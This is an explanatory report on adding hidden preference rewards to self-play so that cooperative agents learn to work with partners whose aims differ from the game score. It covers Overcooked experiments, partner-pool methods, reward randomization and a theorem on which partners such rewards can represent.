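# Adding human preferences and biases to the reward in self-play training of cooperative agents

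## Why agents trained with themselves fail with partners who want something else

Adding human preferences to the reward in self-play is a way to train software agents to cooperate with people they have never met. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have tried it mostly in a cooking video game, and also in simulated driving. It is meant to fix a problem with agents that practise only with copies of themselves, which is that they never practise with a partner whose aims differ from the game's score.

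### Self-play, best responses and conventions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, to increase the total reward over a game. In the cooperative games in this report, all players share one score, the task reward.

J(π₁, π₂) is the average task reward that two policies earn together. Self-play searches for a policy π that makes J(π, π) large by having the learner play with a copy of itself or with a partner that trains alongside it. The best response to a fixed partner policy is the policy that earns the highest average reward with that partner. When self-play works, it produces a policy that responds well to itself, but nothing in the training makes it a good response to anyone else.

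That weakness does little harm in competitive games, where self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains the difference with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, a program that plans for a perfect opponent picks the branch worth 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the program picks a branch worth 8, assuming its partner will make the right move. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

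Cooperation can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give the example of two agents that meet head-on. They can pass with A going left and B going right, or the other way round, and either convention works if both keep to it. Carroll and colleagues mention a much stranger convention, in which agents trained together on the card game Hanabi used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess.

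Zero-shot coordination means cooperating, without further training, with a partner the agent never met in training. An easy way to test it is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

### The kitchen

Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built for research. Two cooks move around a small grid, making and serving onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, take it out with a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on the tile in front. Games in these experiments usually last 400 steps, and both cooks can see the whole kitchen.

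The kind of cooperation the game requires depends on the floor plan. Carroll and colleagues designed the first five layouts below. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) added the last two in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* because they wanted kitchens where the cooks could reasonably disagree about what to make.

| Layout | Soups on order | What the cooks have to manage |
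|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Onion | Moving through a tight shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion | Splitting the work, since one cook is better placed to deliver and the other is closer to the onions |
| Coordination Ring | Onion | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Onion | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
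| Counter Circuit | Onion | Passing onions over the middle counter, which is quicker than carrying them round |
| Distant Tomato | Onion; tomato | Settling on one kind of soup |
| Many Orders | Onion; tomato; one onion with two tomatoes | Keeping three pots busy, including the one in the middle |

### What happened in 2019

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked with each other, trained a model to predict each player's next action, and used this human proxy as a test partner. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but so much worse with the proxy that they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated human play. An agent trained with another imitation model, built from separate recordings, did clearly better with the proxy. When sixty people recruited online played with the agents, the pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained with a human model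 beat the self-play agents on three layouts and roughly tied with the best of them on two.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents moved in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during each part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

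Part of the failure comes from a change in the situations agents face, in addition to clashing conventions. During self-play, an agent's own habits determine which situations come up, and a new partner produces different ones. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a shift in the distribution of game histories: the agent optimised its play for one distribution and now faces another. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) measured how much the shift matters. They trained ten self-play agents on each of the five original layouts and paired them with each other. On Asymmetric Advantages, the agents scored 278 both with themselves and with each other. On Counter Circuit, they scored 163 with themselves and 59 with each other.

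Gessler and colleagues then changed only the states from which training episodes began, using states collected from games between the ten agents. Each agent still trained only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 on Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 on Forced Coordination, close to the self-play score of 200. They concluded that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in 2019 but thought it unlikely.

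That is a serious reason for caution about Overcooked scores. However, all the agents in that experiment trained on the same task reward, so the cross-play gap cannot reflect differences in what partners want.

### Train the partners first

The ideal agent would maximise the average of J(π_A, π_H), where π_A is its own policy and π_H ranges over the policies of the people it will meet. Nobody knows those policies in advance, so a two-stage procedure uses substitutes. The first stage trains a partner pool, a set of policies that stand in for future partners. The second stage freezes the pool and trains a new policy, the adaptive agent, to score well with whichever member it draws. The agent has to work out during play what sort of partner it has, so Yu and colleagues give it a network with memory, which lets it use the partner's earlier moves when choosing its own.

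Everything now depends on who is in the pool. Three methods, none of which uses human data, fill it in different ways.

Fictitious Co-Play, by Strouse and colleagues, is the simplest. It trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights, in the hope that they will settle on different conventions. It also keeps three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The early snapshots stand in for unskilled partners. Without them, the adaptive agent's average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

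Maximum Entropy Population-based training pays the pool members to be unpredictable. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, average the action probabilities of all pool members in a given state s, which gives a mean policy π̄. Each member then trains with a copy of itself on the reward

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s),

where R is the task reward, a is the action and α sets the size of the bonus. The rarer an action is across the pool, the more it earns. In the second stage, partners with whom the adaptive agent does badly come up more often. Without the bonus, Zhao and colleagues saw agent pairs repeat much the same routine: one cook passes three onions, then a plate, and the other delivers. With the bonus, one cook would pass two plates in a row or throw an onion into a random spot.

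Trajectory diversity compares whole games. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train n pool policies π₁ to πₙ and a common best response, BR, at the same time, so as to maximise

Σᵢ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(BR, BR) + α · D(π₁, …, πₙ).

The last term, D, grows as the policies produce more distinguishable game histories. Lupu and colleagues tested it on a one-move game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and ten of the hundred cells give a reward of 1. Two of the ten share a column, so the player who picks that column succeeds with either of two rows. Agents trained separately settled on different cells and did little better than chance when paired. Best responses to the diverse pools reliably chose the shared column. The full paper under the same title, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), applied the method to Hanabi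 and improved cross-play scores there too.

Yu and colleagues reimplemented all three methods for their comparisons, with some changes. Every pool has 36 members, each partner is equally likely to be chosen, and trajectory diversity runs in two stages like the others. Fictitious Co-Play and the maximum-entropy method are still the usual baselines. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, includes both among the six methods it tests with human players.

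Training with a more diverse pool of partners does not always help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) argues that statistical measures such as trajectory diversity ignore the task, so two routes to the same onion dispenser count as different behaviour. Lupu and colleagues had anticipated this problem and included a setting that makes their measure more local, which keeps trivial differences from using up the whole bonus. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues built the most behaviourally diverse Overcooked pool of any they compared, but the agent trained against it coordinated worse with new partners, so a diverse pool can evidently still lack the kinds of variety that matter.

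### Everyone in the pool is after the same score

The formulas above all include the task reward. It is the only goal in Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method adds a bonus for rare actions to it (R), and trajectory diversity includes it in every J. Yu and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming that any future partner will be "*precisely* optimizing the specified game reward". "Precisely" is a little unfair to Fictitious Co-Play, whose half-trained snapshots optimise the reward quite badly, but those snapshots were still trained on the same reward as the finished agents. People can have aims of their own even when given a clear objective, as Yu and colleagues point out from work in economics and game theory.

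Some people in the 2019 study plainly wanted to do something other than make soup. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 game records before their main analysis. They found that many players had not been trying to do the task and had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would break. There are good reasons to clean data like this, but it also removes the partners who most clearly wanted something else.

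The Distant Tomato kitchen illustrates the consequences of this assumption. Onion soup takes 20 steps to cook and tomato soup takes 10. Each earns 20 points, but a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. The tomatoes are so far away that the extra walking outweighs the faster cooking, so onion soup is the efficient choice. When Yu and colleagues ran Fictitious Co-Play in this kitchen, every policy in the pool converged on onion soup, so the adaptive agent learned to fetch onions and cook onion soup.

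Suppose that agent is paired with a person who dislikes onions. The person has crossed the kitchen twice to put two tomatoes in a pot. The agent then adds an onion, which fills the pot. The pot starts cooking automatically, and the dish is worthless. Yu and colleagues observed this kind of spoiled order with a human partner.

The agent fails here even by the task reward it was trained on. With two tomatoes already in the pot, adding a third leads to 20 points and adding an onion leads to none, so the best response to a partner determined to cook tomatoes is to help. The adaptive agent's goal therefore needs no correction, but it lacked a practice partner who cooks tomatoes. Its memory doesn't help, because no training partner made a habit of cooking tomatoes and the agent had no chance to learn how to respond.

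A more varied pool of the usual kind would probably not have reliably supplied a partner who makes tomato soup. An entropy bonus rewards unusual moves one at a time, but making tomato soup takes a long run of deliberate moves, each a detour from the easier onion soup. Yu and colleagues found the same bias towards onions when agents trained by all three methods played with people. For the maximum-entropy method, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the agent will do with a human, but only if some pool member plays nearly as that human does. A pool of onion cooks doesn't meet that condition for a human who makes tomato soup. The starting-state remedy of Gessler and colleagues would probably fall short too, since it gathers its states from self-play agents, and onion cooks seldom leave tomatoes in a pot.

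### Convention, skill and preference

A partner can be unfamiliar in three ways. They may follow a different convention, such as going clockwise round the ring when anticlockwise works equally well. They may be more or less skilled at the job. They may also have different preferences about the outcome, which are separate from skill, since a person who dislikes onions may cook excellent tomato soup.

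A partner's conventions, lack of skill and preferences can look alike in play. A player who keeps fetching tomatoes may love tomatoes, or may not have noticed that onions are quicker. Further training on the task reward affects the three differently. It leaves a convention in place, because the alternative is no better. It turns a novice into an expert, so snapshots taken along the way provide a range of skill without extra training. It also turns a tomato cook into an onion cook, so more random seeds and snapshots will not add a steady tomato cook to the pool. Something other than the task reward has to shape that partner. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which Yu and colleagues propose, does this by giving the training partner its own reward function.

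## How a preference term enters self-play training

Hidden-Utility Self-Play keeps the two stages of filling a pool with partners and then training an adaptive agent to work with them. Yu and colleagues change how half of the partners learn by training each one in a modified game where the two players have different rewards.

### Two players with different rewards

The modified game has the same states, actions and rules as the original, but two reward functions. The task reward, R_t, is the ordinary score. The hidden reward, R_w, stands for one player's tastes, and only that player can see it. Yu and colleagues call this a hidden-utility Markov game. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' actions.)

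The player with the hidden reward is the biased partner, whose policy is π_w. Call the other player the helper, with policy π_a. J(π_a, π_w | R) is the average total of reward R when these two play together. During training:

- the helper adjusts π_a to raise J(π_a, π_w | R_t);
- the biased partner adjusts π_w to raise J(π_a, π_w | R_w).

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can raise its own total reward by changing policy alone. In practice, the two players train together until their behaviour settles, and Yu and colleagues treat the result as an approximate equilibrium. This is self-play only in the broad sense of training together, since neither player is a copy of the other.

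The helper is not the final agent because it trains with only one biased partner and adapts to that partner's habits, as any self-play agent would. Only the biased partner goes into the pool. The helper's goal still matters, because the partner forms its habits while playing with the helper. For example, if a partner that prefers cooking tomatoes trained with a helper that shared this preference, it would never have to deal with a teammate that prefers cooking onions.

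A small invented game shows how the hidden reward changes the outcome. Two cooks, a helper and a biased partner, each choose an ingredient once. The task reward is 20 if both choose onion, 12 if both choose tomato, and 0 if they choose differently. The partner also gets a bonus of w for choosing tomato, whatever the helper does. Each cell below lists the helper's reward first and the partner's second.

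| | Partner chooses onion | Partner chooses tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Helper chooses onion | 20, 20 | 0, w |
| Helper chooses tomato | 0, 0 | 12, 12 + w |

At w = 10, both matches are stable. When both cooks choose onion, the partner earns 20 and would get 10 by switching alone. When both choose tomato, the partner earns 22, and either cook would drop to 0 by switching alone. Above w = 20, the onion match is no longer stable, because the partner earns more from choosing tomato alone than from matching on onions. The helper earns nothing from a mismatch, so it also chooses tomato and earns 12.

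Training can settle on tomatoes well before w reaches 20. Suppose both cooks start by choosing at random, and each then shifts its probabilities in small steps, in proportion to its expected gain. With a random helper, the partner averages 10 from onion and 6 + w from tomato, so tomato is better for it by w − 4. The helper averages 10 from onion and 6 from tomato, so onion is better for it by 4. If both learn at the same speed, the larger of these two differences determines the outcome, and the tipping point is w = 8. At w = 10, these two cooks would settle on tomatoes even though onions would also be a stable choice.

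### Turning a taste into event weights

In principle, the hidden reward could be any function of the state and the actions, which is far too large a space to search. Yu and colleagues narrow it down by assuming that people's tastes mostly concern events, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. The hidden reward is then a weighted sum:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σₖ wₖ · φₖ(s, a₁, a₂), with |wₖ| ≤ C_max for every k.

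Here φₖ records whether event k happens when the cooks take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s. The event weight wₖ is the reward for that event, or the penalty if it is negative, and C_max limits its magnitude. Another weight, either 0 or 1, multiplies the game's own reward for completing an order, so the partner's goal either includes that reward in full or leaves it out.

For each weight, Yu and colleagues choose a short list of allowed values by hand and pick one uniformly at random. The lists depend on the kitchen. The onion-only column below covers Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

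| Event | Onion-only kitchens | Distant Tomato | Many Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | – | 0, 10, 20 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Picking up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 | −3, 0, 3 |
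| Putting a tomato in a pot | – | −10, 0, 10 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Adding an ingredient that leaves a sellable soup possible | – | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient without lowering the pot's best possible reward | – | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0 |
| Adding an ingredient that makes the pot worthless | – | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Weight on the game's order reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

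Suppose the reward drawn for the partner in Distant Tomato is −5 for taking an onion, 20 for taking a tomato and 10 for putting a tomato in a pot. The order reward of 20 stays, and everything else is set to 0. A partner working alone then gets 20 − 3 × 5 = 5 for an onion soup and 20 + 3 × (20 + 10) = 110 for a tomato soup. This difference more than makes up for the long walk to the tomatoes, so training on this reward should produce a partner that consistently cooks tomato soup, which the other pools lacked.

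Other draws produce stranger partners. About half of them set the order reward to 0, so the partner gains nothing from the completed order itself. In about a quarter, the partner also loses 10 for each delivery. A partner rewarded only for taking tomatoes has no reason to cook them and can leave them on the counters. Some draws give a partner 10 for ruining a pot.

The search is only partly random, because the lists already reflect a good deal of human judgement. In the tomato kitchens, a draw may penalize a partner for taking an onion from the dispenser but never for taking a tomato, and it may reward ruining a pot but never penalize it. Yu and colleagues mention the need for domain knowledge in choosing the events as a limitation of the method.

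The search also samples few of the possible weight combinations in the more complicated kitchens. The onion-only lists allow 216 combinations, and the Distant Tomato lists allow 34,992. Yu and colleagues train 36 biased partners, which cover at most a sixth of the combinations in an onion-only kitchen and about one in a thousand in Distant Tomato. The partners probably cover a much larger share of the possible behaviours, since many combinations lead to the same way of playing.

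Ordinary self-play in Overcooked usually relies on reward shaping, which gives agents extra reward for useful steps toward making a soup. Yu and colleagues leave shaping out when they train biased partners. This seems sensible, since shaping would give every partner the same preferences on top of the ones sampled for it.

### Filtering out near-duplicates

Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a pool of 36 biased partners may contain many near-copies. Yu and colleagues filter the pool by comparing how the partners behave.

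They first let each biased partner i play with its own helper and take the average number of times each event k occurs in a game, ECₖ⁽ⁱ⁾. The event-based diversity of a subset S of partners is then

ED(S) = Σ_{i,j∈S} Σₖ cₖ · |ECₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ECₖ⁽ʲ⁾|, where cₖ = 1 / maxᵢ ECₖ⁽ⁱ⁾.

The formula sums the differences in event counts over all pairs of partners. The constant cₖ divides each count by the highest count any partner reaches for that event. Without it, common events such as picking up onions would outweigh rare ones such as deliveries.

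There are about nine billion ways to choose 18 partners out of 36, so the filter chooses them greedily. It starts with one random partner and keeps adding whichever remaining partner raises ED the most until it has 18.

For example, suppose partner A puts 30 onions in pots and delivers 10 soups per game, B puts in 27 and delivers 9, and C puts in 3 and delivers none. The difference between A and B is 3/30 + 1/10 = 0.2. Between A and C it is 27/30 + 10/10 = 1.9. If the filter starts with A, it adds C next and leaves B for later.

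Event counts miss some differences that matter. For example, two cooks who make the same soups but walk round the ring in opposite directions have the same counts. Summing the differences also favours extremes and does not always reject a near-copy. Suppose onions are the only event, and the subset already has one partner who uses none and one who uses 30. A third partner who uses 1 onion scores 1 + 29 = 30, and one who uses 15 scores 15 + 15 = 30, so the near-copy scores the same as the partner in the middle. This is probably a smaller problem in practice, because with a dozen kinds of event, some other partner will often differ more from the subset than the near-copy does.

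### Training the adaptive agent

The final pool of 36 partners combines the 18 surviving biased partners with 18 checkpoints from policies trained on the task reward. Yu and colleagues train six of these policies with the maximum-entropy method and save each at the start, middle and end of training. Adding the checkpoints shifts the pool back towards the task reward, and Yu and colleagues report that the mixture improves results.

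The second stage runs as it does for the other methods. The adaptive agent never receives the preference term, either as a reward or as an input. When its partner is a tomato lover, the agent gets the usual 20 points for a tomato soup and no extra reward for satisfying the partner's preference.

So the agent learns to satisfy a partner's preferences only when that raises the score. If a partner likes piling dishes on the counters and doesn't care about soup, the agent learns to work around the dishes.

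The adaptive agent has a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The biased partners have simpler networks with no memory, so they can react to the current state of the kitchen but cannot learn about the other cook during a game.

The training algorithm, MAPPO, uses two networks for the agent. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates future reward, which helps to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. The critic's input includes the partner's identity, because 50 points might be a good result with one partner and a poor one with another. The actor's input omits it because this information won't be available when the agent plays with a person. The critic is no longer needed after training.

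For one kitchen, the method needs 36 self-play runs for the biased partners, half of which it then discards, plus six policies trained on the task reward. The adaptive agent trains for 100 million steps, with 300 games running in parallel. For the first stage, the settings table lists 10 million steps, while the main text lists 100 million for each policy. Yu and colleagues name the computation needed to build a diverse pool as one of the method's main limitations.

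The adaptive agent also gets reward shaping during training. In the other kitchens these bonuses fade to zero by the end of training, but in Distant Tomato they fade only to half strength, and some of them concern tomatoes directly. At full strength, the agent gets 10 points for taking a tomato when its partner isn't holding one and an unfilled pot contains only tomatoes. It gets 5 more for adding a tomato without lowering the pot's best possible reward, and loses 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These terms reward the agent for finishing a tomato soup that is already under way and penalize it for starting one. They are the same whoever the partner is, so they are separate from the partner's hidden reward, but the agent's helpfulness in this kitchen may not come from the pool alone. The appendix describes reward shaping as part of training for all the methods, so the rival agents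 apparently received the same bonuses.

### Why the mix of partners matters

Suppose the invented game now lasts ten rounds with the same partner, and each cook sees the other's choice after every round. The first stage has produced two kinds of partner, one that always chooses onion and one that always chooses tomato. A quarter of the pool are tomato partners. The agent's possible policies earn the following task rewards:

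| Agent's policy | With an onion partner | With a tomato partner | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always onion | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Always tomato | 0 | 120 | 30 |
| Onion first, then copy the partner's last choice | 200 | 108 | 177 |
| Tomato first, then copy the partner's last choice | 180 | 120 | 165 |

Opening with onion and then copying is the best of the four. With a tomato partner, it wastes the first round and then earns 12 points in each of the other nine. An agent that knew its partner's type from the start would average 180, only 3 points more. These totals exclude the bonus w, which produced the tomato partners in the first stage.

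If the pool contained no tomato partners, the agent would average 200 whether it always chose onion or opened with onion and then copied its partner. Training would not favor copying, and the difference would show up only when the agent met a real tomato lover. An agent that cannot remember the previous round cannot copy, so in the pool with tomato partners it could do no better than 150. Memory matters less in the real kitchen, because both cooks can see two tomatoes sitting in a pot.

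The share of each partner type in the pool also determines what the agent does before it has any evidence about its partner. Once tomato partners make up more than five eighths of the pool, the agent's expected reward is higher if it opens with tomato. A designer who fills half the pool with policies trained on the task reward is in effect guessing how often the agent will meet people who mainly want points.

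### Where random reward weights came from

Random reward weights began as a way to find better solutions to a game. Tang, Yu and colleagues studied games where cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021). Three of the researchers later worked on Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

Tang and colleagues start with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. In their example, both get 4 if they hunt the stag together and 1 if both go for the hare. If only one goes for the hare, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets −10. Hunting the stag together is a stable outcome and the best one, but a hunter who isn't sure the other will go for the stag does better with the hare.

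Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how often ordinary training finds the stag. Call the four payoffs a (both stag), b (hare alone), c (stag alone) and d (both hare), and define ε by a − b = ε(d − c). If both hunters start with random probabilities and learn by policy gradient, which shifts each probability in the direction that raises expected reward, the chance that they end up hunting the stag is at most

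(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

With the example payoffs, ε is 1/11 and the limit is about 16%. If the loss for hunting the stag alone is 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 2%.

To fix this, they draw all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, train on the altered game, repeat this N times, and test each resulting pair of policies on the original game. They prove that the probability of at least one pair hunting the stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, however dangerous the original game is, so ten draws are enough for 99%. In the onion-and-tomato game, a bonus of 10 likewise moved the players to a different outcome that was already stable.

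For larger games, Tang and colleagues use the weighted sum of events that Hidden-Utility Self-Play later adopted. In their Monster-Hunt game, two players move around a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearest player. Each player earns 5 points when they catch the monster together, a player who gets an apple earns 2, and a player who meets the monster alone loses 2. The original game therefore has the weights (5, 2, −2). The method trains pairs of policies under other weights, picks the pair that does best under the original weights, and trains it further on the original game.

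They also reused the leftover policies as practice partners for an adaptive agent. As in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the agent had a recurrent network, and only the critic received the partner's identity. In Monster-Hunt, they took policies from eight sets of weights, trained the agent with half of them and tested it with the other half. With an unfamiliar partner that hunted cooperatively, the agent took part in 20.9 joint catches per game and ate 3.3 apples. With one that only ate apples, it took part in 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples.

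Tang and colleagues ran a harder test in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells. Halfway through the game, the partner switched from cooperative to competitive or the other way round. After a switch to a competitive partner, the adaptive agent earned a reward of 0.7, close to the 0.8 of an agent trained purely to compete. After a switch to a cooperative partner, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a purely cooperative agent and 1.1 for a purely competitive one. They describe the adaptive agent's rewards as close to those of the specialists, which slightly overstates the second result.

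In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, Yu and colleagues apply the random weights only to the partner, whereas Tang and colleagues apply the same weights to both players. In the one-round version of the onion-and-tomato game, the bonus must exceed 8 to tip training towards tomato if only the partner receives it, but only 4 if both cooks do. Yu and colleagues also have a different purpose from Tang and colleagues, who were looking for policies that score better in the original game. They want the tomato cook in the pool even though tomato soup scores worse, because a person might cook that way.

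### How much of the task reward should the partner keep?

Later work uses the same basic idea with different rewards for the partner. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses preference terms to build partners for testing agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses them to fill both its training and test pools. In the table, r is the task reward, and the sums run over events k as before.

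| Source | Partner's reward | Limits on the weights | Other player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | w₀ · r + Σ wₖφₖ, with w₀ equal to 0 or 1 | Each weight comes from a short list | r |
| Wang and colleagues | r + Σ wₖφₖ | Maximum size, and a maximum number of non-zero weights | r |
| *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* | r + temporary shaping + Σ wₖφₖ | Weights follow a normal distribution, smaller for common events | The same form, with its own random weights |

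Wang and colleagues always keep the task reward so that the partner will not sabotage the game. They also cap the number of non-zero weights to rule out unusual behaviour. A partner might have a strong preference for tomatoes and against carrying dishes, but it won't have ten preferences at once. This makes partners easier to describe, and probably closer to most people who are trying to play properly.

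Keeping the task reward doesn't guarantee cooperation by itself. Suppose a partner loses 10 for every onion it puts in a pot. Making an onion soup alone loses it 30 and earns it 20, so it won't make one, even though it still gets the full task reward. It might still deliver soups that the other cook has made. Preventing sabotage therefore depends partly on limiting the size of the weights.

Dropping the task reward from some partners, as Yu and colleagues do, can be justified because some people may not care about scoring at all. Partners whose reward ignores the score are closer to those people than any that Wang and colleagues would generate on purpose. The drawback is that some partners in the pool do little that an agent could usefully respond to. Including them makes sense if the agent will meet people who are just playing around, but less sense if everyone it meets will be trying to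 win.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, every agent in every training run gets its own random preference weights, so no helper optimizes the task reward alone. The weights have a magnitude of 0.15 for putting an onion in a pot and for picking up or dropping an item on a counter, and 0.5 for picking up a plate, picking up a soup and delivering a soup. More frequent events get smaller weights so that no event dominates just because it is common.

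These weights are small next to the 20 points for a delivery. If the magnitudes are standard deviations, the random rewards for making and delivering one soup alone typically add up to about 1 point, positive or negative. That could determine which cook fetches the plates, or whether the cooks pass onions over the counter, when the alternatives are about equally good. It is unlikely to make a cook give up an efficient recipe for one it prefers.

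In the one-round onion-and-tomato game, if the partner's reward leaves out the task reward, any bonus above 0 for tomato makes tomato its best choice, whatever the helper does. If the task reward is kept, the bonus must exceed 8 to make training favour tomato and 20 to rule out onions altogether. Bonuses of around 1 point would almost never exceed 8, so nearly every partner in the pool would still cook onions.

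## What a hidden reward can and cannot represent

A large enough bonus for tomatoes makes an onion cook switch to tomatoes. Some partners, such as a person who avoids risks or keeps pressing the wrong button, are harder to describe by their rewards. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward fits any partner whose choices depend only on the current state of the game, but their proof allows much more complicated rewards than the event weights they use in practice.

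### A reward for any fixed policy

A policy π gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. By Lemma 5.1 of Yu and colleagues, for any policy π there is a hidden reward R_w under which the hidden-utility game has a Nash equilibrium (π_a\*, π_w\*) with π_w\* = π. Under that reward, a partner who plays π has no reason to change.

The proof works backwards from the behaviour to the reward. It fixes the partner's policy π_w and gives the helper a best response π_a under the task reward, so the helper has nothing to gain by changing. With π_a also fixed, the helper becomes part of the partner's environment. When the partner takes action a in state s, the chance of moving to state s′ is

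P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã P(s′ | s, a, ã) · π_a(ã | s),

where ã runs over the helper's possible actions. The partner now faces a one-player problem, and the proof needs a reward that makes π_w the best solution to it.

This is difficult when π_w mixes several actions in the same state. A one-player problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes, so an ordinary reward can't make a mixture strictly better than everything else. Yu and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, which pays a player for being unpredictable. The bonus in state s is α times the entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where α sets its size. The best policy then satisfies

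π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards.

Taking logarithms turns the probabilities back into rewards. The formula in the appendix simplifies to

R_w(s, a) = α log π_w(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and V can be any function of the state. The simplest choice is V = 0, which leaves α log π_w(a | s). Under this reward, the partner earns more for the actions it takes often than for the ones it takes rarely.

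For example, suppose a cook chooses a tomato 90% of the time and an onion 10% of the time, and α is 1. The reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 for a tomato and log 0.1 = −2.30 for an onion. The cook's own habit earns the highest total:

| Chance of choosing a tomato | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

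Other choices of V change the rewards but not the behaviour. They add reward when the partner enters certain states and subtract it when the partner leaves them, which reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with an entropy bonus and fixed rules of the game, rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ only by potential shaping and in situations that never arise.

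### From one person to a population

Yu and colleagues extend the lemma to a whole population. Let P_H be the unknown distribution of human policies. Theorem 5.1 is that, for any ε > 0, there is a distribution P_R of hidden rewards, and a rule π̃_w that gives the partner an equilibrium policy for each reward, with the following property. If the adaptive agent's policy π_A maximises its average task reward with partners drawn this way, E[J(π_A, π̃_w(R_w))], then

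E[J(π_A, π_H)] ≥ max_π′ E[J(π′, π_H)] − ε,

where the averages in the last line are over human policies π_H drawn from P_H. An agent that trains perfectly with the right artificial partners would therefore do almost as well with people as any agent could.

The proof rounds each human policy to the nearest one whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/K, which leaves a finite number of policies. If |A| is the number of actions and no single reward is larger than R_max, this rounding changes an agent's average score by at most 2|A|R_max / (K(1 − γ)²).

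The lemma gives a hidden reward for each grid policy, and we can choose V so that no two policies share a reward. Each reward gets the same probability as its policy, so training with these rewards is equivalent to training with the rounded population. The rounding error counts twice, once for the trained agent and once for the ideal agent, so a grid with K ≥ 4|A|R_max / (ε(1 − γ)²) is fine enough.

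Overcooked has six actions and gives 20 points per soup. If ε is the reward for one soup and γ is 0.99, K is 240,000, and the proof's upper limit on the number of grid policies is about 2 × 10³² even for a kitchen with a single state. A real pool would need far fewer partners, since most of these policies differ in ways that hardly affect the score, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

### What the theorem leaves open

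The proof builds P_R by copying the probabilities in P_H, so writing down P_R requires already knowing how people play. The theorem shows that a good distribution of rewards exists, but not how to find it. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewards could be much simpler to describe than policies. This is plausible if people's tastes mostly concern a few events, but the proof doesn't show it, because it uses a separate reward for every grid policy.

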